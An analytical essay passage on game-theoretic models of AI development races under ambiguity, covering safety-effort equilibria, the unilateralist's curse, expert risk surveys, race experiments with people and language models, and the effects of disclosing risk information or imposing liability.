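A firm departs from its plan in this way only when the worst case changes over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's race with a constant but unknown hazard, the highest hazard is the worst case at every date, so a maxmin firm stops when it planned to.

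### When the danger outlasts the race

Stopping may not remove the danger. A system that already exists might still cause a disaster years after its developer stops improving it. Fudenberg and Koh consider this possibility in their conclusion. A firm then faces the current hazard whether or not it stops, so continuing costs it only the increase in the hazard. It continues as long as

growth of profit > (yearly increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

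The hazard is now in the denominator, so a higher hazard prolongs the race. With the same profit growth as before, a discount rate of 0.05 and a hazard that rises by 0.005 a year, the firms stop at t = 4.6 if the hazard starts at 0.02 and at t = 11.4 if it starts at 0.10. Firms that face a high hazard already expect little future profit, so they lose less when the hazard rises a bit more.

Maxmin firms that do not know the initial hazard would therefore race for longer, while firms that fear a faster increase would stop sooner. If the hazard starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.01 a year, they stop at t = 1.6.

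### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms would do this voluntarily. In its model, there is no hazard below a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Each firm chooses its own speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, so it can pause and resume. Above the threshold, the hazard continues even during a pause, until safety catches up.

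A firm's profit grows at the rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at the rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β. (These letters have nothing to do with the contest exponent used earlier.) Suppose both firms are exactly on the line and the hazard above it is constant. If r is the discount rate, keeping pace with safety forever is worth

1 / [r - g(α - β)]

for each unit of current profit, and racing together forever is worth

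1 / [r + hazard - (α - β)].

Racing is worth more than pacing if the hazard is below (1 - g)(α - β), the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing. Below this cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing.

A second cutoff, (1 - g)α, applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the firm slows to the speed of safety for a while, it gives up growth of (1 - g)α but avoids the hazard. Above this cutoff, the firm does better by slowing down, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

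Let α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.15. To add ambiguity, suppose the hazard above the line is only known to be between 0.02 and 0.12, and the speed of safety progress between 0.2 and 0.8. A pessimist fears a high hazard, which lowers the value of racing, and slow safety progress, which lowers the value of pacing.

| What the firms plan for | Hazard | Speed of safety | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
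| Middle values | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Racing or pacing |
| Highest hazard | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.10 | Pacing only |
| Slowest safety progress | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.08 and 0.16 | Racing only |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.08 and 0.16 | Racing or pacing |

Pessimism about the hazard favours pacing. Pessimism about safety progress instead favours racing, because keeping pace with slow safety research means giving up most of the growth the firms could have had. The reasoning is similar for severity and effectiveness in the single-choice race.

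The two kinds of pessimism cancel out in the last row, but this depends on the values chosen. With a highest hazard of 0.07 and a slowest speed of 0.2, the firms would race. Firms can also watch the safety line rise, so they may learn its speed long before they learn the hazard.

The firms' starting point also matters. Firms already far above the line would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and they would be in danger and not growing while they waited. With the middle values, two firms at the same level prefer waiting to racing only if they are less than about 0.8 years of full-speed development above the line, a distance that safety takes about 1.7 years to cover. If they start further above the line, they race forever.

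Planning for the highest hazard raises the limit to about 2.0 years of development, and also planning for slow safety progress lowers it to about 0.4 years. A warning that safety research is going badly could therefore persuade firms that are slightly ahead of it to stop waiting.

The paper also considers firms that hide their newest systems until deployment, which lets a firm build up a lead before its rival notices. With the middle values, pacing survives only if the delay between development and deployment is at most about 4.7 years. With a hazard of 0.12, it survives any delay, but with a hazard of 0.07 and a safety speed of 0.2, it fails however short the delay is.

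### Waiting to learn

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. States or companies may also wait so that they themselves can learn to use a technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states in this position. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. At the highest level, the technology is completely safe. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity.

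Suppose both states are at the middle level and expect to wait until one of them reaches the top. Each then has an even chance of losing, so waiting has an expected cost of e/2. A state does better by deploying the weaker version now if

(chance that this ends the race) × e/2 > chance that it causes a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. The left side is then 0.075. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is between 2% and 10%. A state that acts on the average of 6% deploys. A state with maxmin preferences acts on 10% and waits, provided the most powerful version is too dangerous to be worth deploying.

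Waiting is attractive in this model because it always leads to a safe technology. If even the mature technology had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the expected loss from waiting would rise from 0.15 to 0.235. The left side would then be 0.1175, and the maxmin state would deploy at once. A state that doubts today's version is safe has more reason to wait, but less if it also doubts that more research will solve the problem.

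Stafford and colleagues find that a known increase in risk can make the race safer. In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version that each state can build has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Above 17%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20%, the leader can too. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. States that did not know the risk and feared the worst would hold back even when the true risk was lower.

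Being behind makes some states more reckless. If enmity is high and a primitive version of the technology has a good chance of winning, a lagging state deploys it without understanding it well. If that state caught up, it would be more careful because it could deploy an equally powerful version more safely. If enmity is low or the primitive version rarely works, a lagging state waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

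### Deploying before a rival does

The value of waiting disappears if a developer is sure that its rival will not wait. Tan builds a model on this assumption. Two players can deploy a system that is worth V if it is safe, and deploying it costs I. The survival probability is q, and a catastrophe costs each player D, whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- for the player that deploys first: qV - (1 - q)D - I
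- for the other player: -(1 - q)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. A player prefers to go first as soon as V exceeds I/q, however large D is. If I is 10, D is 50 and q is 0.8, players deploy when V reaches 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

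Not knowing D therefore doesn't affect when the players deploy, but not knowing q does. Both payoffs are lowest when q is lowest, so if q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, maxmin players plan for 0.5 and wait until V reaches 20. As in the earlier race where speed cost money, doubt about surviving makes them less willing to pay for the prize. But at q = 0.5, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 70, so the suicide region is much wider than before.

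Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. But an accident could also lower their estimate of q, which would delay deployment under Tan's formula.

The prediction depends even more on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy. Inside the suicide region, both players would be better off if neither deployed. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms in a similar position stop because each can see the other stop and knows that the other will want to follow if it stops first. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the players in that model cannot hope that the rival will stop if they do.

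The size of the catastrophe matters again if the two systems are not equally safe. A player that thinks its own system is safer gains an extra D × (own q - rival's q) from going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Ambiguity can create this premium even between players whose systems seem equally safe on average. Suppose a developer puts its own survival probability between 0.75 and 0.85 and its rival's between 0.6 and 1, because it knows less about the rival's system. Both ranges are centred on 0.8, but a maxmin developer compares their lower ends, 0.75 and 0.6, so it deploys sooner, when V reaches 3.3 instead of 12.5.

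In that example, the developer used one worst case for going first and another for going second. Hellmann and Thijssen (2015), in *Ambiguity in a Real Option Game*, found that the same can happen when both roles depend on a single unknown quantity. In their model, which has no disaster, two firms choose when to invest in a market that grows at an uncertain rate. The first to invest has the market to itself until the other follows. One firm knows the average growth rate, and the other has maxmin preferences over a range of possible rates.

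The worst case for the firm that invests second is always the slowest growth. Slow growth also reduces the first firm's profits, but fast growth brings its competitor into the market sooner. If the competitor's entry would cut the first firm's profits by a large enough share, its worst case switches to the fastest growth as entry nears. Similarly, an AI developer could fear slow progress while it is behind and fast progress once it is ahead.

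Hellmann and Thijssen keep the firm's plans consistent by using a rectangular set of beliefs, in which growth can take any rate in the range at every moment. The firm therefore never learns, so ten years of rapid growth would leave it as worried about slow growth as it was at the start.

Ambiguity can also decide which firm leads in their model. In their example, a firm that knows the growth rate is 2% and does not fear being overtaken invests when the market reaches a size of 4.0. A maxmin firm that thinks growth could be as low as 1% waits for a size of about 4.2. The firm with the lower investment cost always invests first when there is no ambiguity, but with enough ambiguity, its less worried rival can invest first despite having higher costs.

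## Developers who hold different beliefs about the risk

In most of the races so far, the two developers had the same information and the same attitude to ambiguity, but real developers differ in both. When nobody knows the true probabilities, two competent teams can study the same evidence and plan for different dangers.

Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same prior cannot disagree if their current beliefs are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. That assumption is especially hard to defend when nobody has measured the risk function.

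Two developers can also plan differently even when they agree on the facts. Suppose both know only that severity is either 0.4 or 0.8. Developer A has maxmin preferences, so it plans for the worse value, 0.8. Developer B gives the two values equal weight and maximises expected payoff, so it plans for 0.6.

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) expected that teams who believe the risk is low would skip safety measures more often. They left the effect on the race as a whole to later models.

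### A worried developer against a less worried one

In the two-developer race with an effectiveness of 1 and a loser's share of zero, developer A's payoff by its own reckoning is

x_A/(x_A + x_B) × (1 - 0.8x_A),

and B's has the same form with 0.6 in place of 0.8. If each knows what the other plans for, their best replies give two equations:

0.8x_A² + 1.6x_Ax_B = x_B
0.6x_B² + 1.2x_Ax_B = x_A

The solution is x_A = 0.440 and x_B = 0.523, so A's safety effort is 0.560 and B's is 0.477. B's effort is higher than the 0.444 it would choose against a rival like itself, and A's is slightly lower than the 0.583 it would choose against another worried developer, because safety efforts in this race are strategic complements.

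| A plans for | B plans for | A's effort | B's effort | A wins | Disaster if severity is 0.6 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.477 | 46% | 29% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.289 | 40% | 37% | 49% |

One worried developer lowers the chance of disaster about half as much as two would. If the true severity is 0.6, A's caution lowers that chance from 33% to 30%, and B's response lowers it further to 29%.

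In this case, A's pessimism slightly raises its chance of a safe win, to 33.6% from the 33.3% it would have if it shared B's view. B benefits more, with a 37.3% chance of a safe win. A gains only because B knows that A is worried. If B thought A was planning for 0.6, B would stay at 0.444 and A's chance would fall to 32.6%. A worried developer therefore has a reason to make its fears public, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

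In the last row of the table, the two developers plan for different severities that average 0.6. If the true severity is 0.6, this disagreement makes disaster more likely than if both had planned for 0.6, because the less worried developer cuts its effort by more than the other raises its own, and the less worried developer also wins more often.

Disagreement about effectiveness follows a similar pattern. Suppose severity is known to be 0.5, A plans for an effectiveness of 1, and B plans for 0.5. Against rivals like themselves, A would choose a safety effort of 0.333 and B would choose none. Against each other, A chooses 0.282 and B chooses 0.084. B does some safety work because its rival is now slower, and A does less because its rival is now faster.

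### When the most reckless developer sets the level

Polborn finds that a careful developer has no such moderating influence. The players in that model agree about the risk but differ in how much they want to win. Because the least careful player determines the risk, a more careful one always loosens its limits to match. All players therefore choose the same limits in every equilibrium where no one randomises.

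A common level can last only if no player gains by going beyond it. The player who values winning most has the most to gain, so that player's preferences alone determine which levels can last.

As an example, measure the value of winning against the harm of a catastrophe, taking a safe defeat as zero. With two players, a linear risk function and a contest exponent of 3, Polborn's formula gives these results for the safest equilibrium:

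- If both value winning at a tenth of the harm, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%.
- If one of them values it at half the harm, the chance is 23%, the same as if both did.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose A and B again plan for severities of 0.8 and 0.6, but the less careful of the two now determines the risk. At any common effort above 0.444, B gains by speeding up. Once B has settled at 0.444, A would lose speed without lowering the risk if it were more careful, so it also chooses 0.444. If severity is really 0.6, the chance of disaster is 33%, the same as if A had also planned for 0.6.

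This example has the same contest, payoffs and beliefs as before, and changes only whose safety effort determines the risk. When the risk depends only on the winner's effort, A's precautions protect everyone in the 46% of cases where A wins, but when it depends on the least careful developer's effort, they protect nobody unless B matches them.

Which assumption suits AI depends on what happens after someone wins. If the first very powerful system lets its owner stop all later ones, only the winner's care matters. If several companies run comparable systems at the same time, Polborn's assumption fits better. Roussel and colleagues assume in their model of two states that only the winner's care matters, but they list this as a limitation because the losing state might still build its own system.

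Polborn's result also weakens when recklessness costs money, for instance because it requires investment. Players who care much less about winning may then be less reckless than the most eager players, which saves them money but still doesn't make anyone safer.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single optimist can also cause harm without any race or selfishness. Bostrom and colleagues consider N people, each able to take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm. The action's true value is V, and each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error. The action goes ahead if at least one estimate is above zero.

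Suppose V is negative, so the action is harmful. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, each person correctly holds back with probability F(-V), and the chance that at least one does not is

1 - F(-V)^N.

If an action's true value V is -1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that somebody does so is 29% with two people, 50% with four and 58% with five. Nobody's estimate is biased, but the group acts too often because it acts whenever the highest estimate is positive. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859, when many others could have done so but had not.

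People can apply the remedy without communicating. Each person's decision matters only if everyone else holds back, so each should ask what the action is worth if their own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best rule when true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two people, or above 1 if there are four.

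Ambiguity aversion can have the same effect by accident. Suppose four people each allow for an error of one standard deviation either way in their estimate and judge the action by the bottom of that range, so they act only if their estimate is above 1. The chance that somebody takes the harmful action falls from 50% to 9%, while an action with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But if one of the four trusts their estimate, the chance of the harmful action rises to 21%.

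AI developers fit this model only partly. They read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent. If half the variance in the errors is shared, the chance of a harmful action with five people falls from 58% to 41%. Developers also gain privately from launching, which makes each of them more willing to act than the model assumes.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when one party can spoil a joint action, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. An AI pause that works only if everyone joins has this weakness, because the least worried developer can end it.

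### Estimates on both sides of the cutoff for pausing

A small difference in beliefs can change a developer's choice between racing and pausing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses is completely safe. Suppose the two states are equally capable and losing safely is worth nothing. With the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

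To see the effect of beliefs, keep that speed advantage fixed and let p be the risk a state attributes to racing. A safe win is again worth 1, and a catastrophe does harm C. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (1 - p - pC). Pausing is therefore the best reply if

p ≥ 0.39/(1 + C).

If the rival races, pausing leaves only an 18% chance of winning, so it takes a higher p to make pausing worthwhile:

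p ≥ 0.32/(0.5 + 0.18C).

| Harm of a catastrophe (C) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p above 19% | p above 47% |
| 2 | p above 13% | p above 37% |
| 5 | p above 6% | p above 22% |
| 9 | p above 4% | p above 15% |

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% from a wide range of estimates. They cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction and an older survey's estimate of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome. With a C of 2, the first cutoff falls within this range, so a state that acts on 5% races whatever its rival does, while one that acts on 15% or 31% pauses if it expects its rival to pause. A maxmin state that accepts the whole range acts on 31%.

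Suppose one state puts the risk at 31% and the other at 5%. The less worried state races. The more worried state also races, because 31% is below the second cutoff of 37%. If C is 5 instead, the more worried state pauses while the other races. The chance of catastrophe is then 82% of what it would be if both raced, because the racing state usually, but not always, wins.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses and the laggard races, which they call "Subversion". Here, differing beliefs produce that outcome even when neither side is ahead. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs to matter but leave them to future work. They also suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues but puts more into safety. This would bring the model closer to the earlier race, where B could respond to A's caution by slowing down a little.

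*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, uses a simpler cutoff. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero, and a side that builds alone is certain to win. With W as the value of winning and D as the harm of doom, mutual pausing can hold if

p > W/(W + D).

The cutoff is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post describes nine as a conservative figure and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. But one reader replied that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, which would put the cutoff at 50% or higher. Leaders who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about pausing because they weigh the outcomes differently.

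### What surveys of experts ask

In surveys, informed people disagree widely about the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Polborn cites a 2023 poll at a Yale meeting in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

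These questions concern the size of the danger, and their answers are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. None of the questions is about how much additional safety effort would reduce the danger.

Of the surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a comparison of two scenarios. In late 2025 the researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts first assumed business as usual, and then that organisations and governments would adopt "pragmatic mitigations". They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

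Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 were still above 5%. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with mitigations, a cut of at most 53%. For competitive dynamics, meaning the race itself, the average fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%, a cut of 40% to 70%.

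One can read these figures as rough limits on effectiveness, if the mitigations count as full safety effort. If severity is 0.215 and effectiveness is 0.53, neither developer in the two-developer race would make any effort beyond business as usual unless the loser's share was above about 0.71.

That calculation needs more information than the survey provides. The race model requires the effect of one developer's extra spending, but the survey's mitigations are a package that many organisations would adopt together, with no stated cost. Two scenarios are also too few to show whether the first measures help more than the last. Saeri and colleagues also count a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a company could survive such an event and keep racing.

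Amodei has argued that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they can use.

### Do people avoid ambiguous losses?

If developers dislike ambiguity, they plan for the worse models. The classic evidence for that dislike comes from bets that people can win, such as Ellsberg's urn bets. But a disaster is a loss, and people often respond differently to ambiguity about losses.

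In *Ambiguity Attitudes*, a 2015 survey of experiments, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reported that people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is fairly likely. Someone who faces a probable loss may prefer unknown odds because they allow some hope of avoiding it.

In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Trautmann tested how more than 500 participants responded to ambiguity about gains and losses at different probabilities. They found the usual aversion to ambiguity for moderately likely gains. With losses or lower probabilities, people were mostly neutral towards ambiguity or sought it.

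This matters most for the race when the danger is large. Developers who know that severity is either 0.4 or 0.8 are fairly likely to suffer a loss if they do no safety work. If they seek ambiguity and plan for the best case, both choose an effort of 0.167. The chance of disaster is then 50% if severity is actually 0.6, compared with 33% for developers who plan for the average and 25% for maxmin developers.

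The worried developer in the earlier example might also face a rival of this kind. The last row of the first table shows this case, in which A plans for 0.8 and B for 0.4.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies, because the stakes were small, the participants decided alone, and people's attitude depends on what they compare the outcome with. A start-up with little to lose may see a disaster as a missed gain, while an established company may see it as the loss of everything it has.

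### Race experiments in which players knew the risk

In two 2026 experiments that used an AI race, the players knew how their choices affected the risk. In each round of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the two players earned 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Each unit was worth two pence.

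Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The instructions gave the exact probability of a setback, which was the share of unsafe choices times the maximum risk. Players saw their current risk on screen every round and had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

People chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. This difference is statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10% group only after their first results differed from their model's predictions.

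The rules of the contest may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe step is enough to win outright. That step carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10% when the maximum is 90%. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize.

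Players' attitudes to known risks did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to one with very uneven payoffs. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose the unsafe option.

*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the same game, with the maximum risk stated in the prompt. It compared 60 plays by each of seven models with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was:

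| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

All players had the same rules and the same three risk levels, so different information about the danger cannot explain this spread. An observer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the Gemini models believed the race was safer.

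Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One set of prompts described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. The share of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model.

A model given a formula may also be unable to use it correctly. When the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, so those models' choices may reflect mistakes as well as attitudes.

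Researchers could test the effect of ambiguity directly by telling one group the maximum risk and another only that it lies between 10% and 90%.

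## What happens when the risk function is disclosed or developers are made liable

If a government institute measures the risk function and tells both developers the result, the ambiguity disappears, but the race does not necessarily become safer. The effect on safety depends on what the developers feared before and which part of the function the institute measured.

### Disclosing severity or effectiveness

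In the two-developer race with a loser's share of zero, suppose both developers learn the result before choosing their safety efforts. An outside observer considers the possible values equally likely, so can average the chance of disaster over them even if the developers will not.

Suppose first that k = 1 and severity is either 0.4 or 0.8. Maxmin developers who do not know the severity plan for 0.8 and choose an effort of 0.583. If the institute reports 0.8, they keep the same effort. If it reports 0.4, they cut their effort to 0.167, and the chance of disaster doubles from 17% to 33%. Both developers are then worse off than they would be without the report, because each one's chance of a safe win falls from 42% to 33%.

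Suppose everyone knows that severity is 0.5 and that effectiveness is either 0.5 or 1. Maxmin developers make no effort before the report on effectiveness, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the reported effectiveness is 0.5, their effort stays at zero. If it is 1, their effort rises to 0.333 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%.

| What the institute discloses | Preferences | Average chance of disaster before | After |
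|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Expected utility | 33% | 33% |
| Severity | Smooth, λ = 10 | 29% | 33% |
| Severity | Maxmin | 25% | 33% |
| Effectiveness | Expected utility | 42% | 42% |
| Effectiveness | Smooth, λ = 10 | 42% | 42% |
| Effectiveness | Maxmin | 50% | 42% |

Maxmin developers already act on the worst case, so disclosure can only confirm their assumptions or show that they were too pessimistic. Those who learn that the danger is milder speed up until they perceive the same risk as before, while those who learn that safety work is effective find it worth slowing down for.

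Disclosure changes what expected-utility developers do in each case, but it doesn't change the average chance of disaster. The equilibrium chance of disaster is 1/3 + (2/3) × a(1 - k), which is linear in a and a × k. Averaging it over the possible cases therefore gives the same result as calculating it from the average values of a and a × k.

This cancellation occurs only if the risk function is linear and the zero lower limit on effort does not constrain developers. If k = 1 and severity is either 0.2 or 0.8, developers who learn that it is 0.2 would choose negative effort if they could. Because effort cannot fall below zero, the chance of disaster stays at 20% in that case, and disclosure lowers the average chance from 33% to 27%.

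Disclosing severity also does harm only if developers had assumed the worst. For ambiguity-seeking developers, who plan for a severity of 0.4, disclosure lowers the average chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. Disclosure also helps if the true severity is worse than anything the developers had considered. Developers who thought severity could be at most 0.6 would raise their effort from 0.444 to 0.583 on learning that it was 0.8.

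If neither severity nor effectiveness is known, an institute might do best to measure only one of them. Suppose severity is 0.4 or 0.8, effectiveness is 0.2 or 0.8, and all four combinations are equally likely. For maxmin developers, the average chance of disaster is then:

| What both developers learn | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% |
| Severity only | 55% |
| Effectiveness only | 45% |
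| Both | 49.7% |

Developers who learn only how effective safety work is still plan for the high severity, and they know when safety work is worth doing. An institute could hardly use this to justify keeping severity secret for long, since developers would ask why it had stopped measuring severity. But the results in the table are a reason to measure effectiveness first.

Disclosure helps most when safety prevents disaster only above a threshold. In the threshold race with a 60% chance of survival below the threshold, developers who knew only that the threshold lay between 0.1 and 0.9 gave up on safety, and the chance of disaster was 40%. If they learn the exact threshold, mutual safety is the only equilibrium below 0.57, mutual safety and racing are both equilibria between 0.57 and 0.8, and racing is the only equilibrium above 0.8. If every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 is equally likely, the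 average chance of disaster falls to 5% if developers trust each other enough to choose safety in the middle range, and to 16% if they don't.

### What a developer would reveal by choice

Developers run many of the tests themselves. Suppose developer A finds that severity is 0.4, while its maxmin rival still plans for 0.8 and assumes that A does too. If A keeps quiet, the rival stays careful and A has a 45% chance of a safe win, compared with 33% if A publishes the result.

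If developer A discovers that safety work is effective, it would rather publish the finding than keep it secret. When severity is 0.5 and only A knows that effectiveness is 1, its rival makes no safety effort and A has a 27% chance of a safe win. Publishing makes the rival slow down and raises that chance to 33%.

A developer in this model therefore reveals whatever makes its rival more careful. An outsider worried about disaster would want the same, at least when the rival is pessimistic. Their interests could still differ for two reasons. A rival that knows A has run the test may infer from A's silence that the danger is mild, and real test results often contain more than the risk function, including clues about how to build a better system.

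### Disclosing capabilities

A developer can use information about the risk function to work out how much a cut in safety would endanger its system, and information about capabilities to work out how much the same cut would improve its chance of winning. In the example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the race was safest when teams had no information about capabilities, but in their model the team with the highest score always wins.

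Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model, with two states as the competitors, and add luck. A state whose score leads by some margin wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(-m × lead)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10.

The comparison covers the same three conditions: states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own. A state that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to catch up, but a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether doing so would help.

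When states' capabilities are made public, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. As m falls, luck becomes more important and close rivals gain less from a small lead, so they quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, most of the danger comes from weak states, whose safety choices change more slowly.

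Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving they had them, and by 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. Public knowledge might have prevented that build-up. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik, however, public knowledge had the opposite effect and prompted the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had been neglecting. These cases do not test the model, because nobody has measured how decisive the races were.

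In a variant of the model, the loser's system also contributes to the danger. If both states' safety levels count equally and enmity is 0.9, a state that knows neither state's capability chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's counted, because its rival gets part of the benefit of its care. With the same range of capabilities and no luck, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

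Everyone in this model knows the risk function, so its results don't show what disclosing it would do. The paper recommends deciding on disclosure case by case, and suggests sharing technology with weak states or paying them to stay out. States in the model also can't react to each other during the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, for example, need to see each other's progress to stop together.

### Evidence that could help rivals

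Evidence of how risky AI development is becoming can also show developers how to speed it up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, the evaluator METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

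Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but outsiders could not examine the best evidence for it. In the two-developer race model, a developer that expects a faster rival puts less effort into safety. Publishing the redacted evidence might have done more harm if it had helped rivals speed up too, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the evidence.

OpenAI instead published figures that month on how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

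As a compromise, outside evaluators can check sensitive evidence and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The division of computing power is close to safety effort as race models define it, but none of these measures shows how much a given effort lowers the chance of disaster.

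### Liability when the odds are unknown

Governments can also change developers' incentives by making them pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the damage no matter how careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. In simple cases, both rules lead the injurer to take the right amount of care if everyone knows the odds and the court sets the right standard.

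In *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, Teitelbaum (2007) finds that neither strict liability nor negligence is efficient in general when an injurer has the neo-additive beliefs described earlier. Ambiguity makes pessimists more careful and optimists less careful, but negligence seems to be less affected by ambiguity than strict liability.

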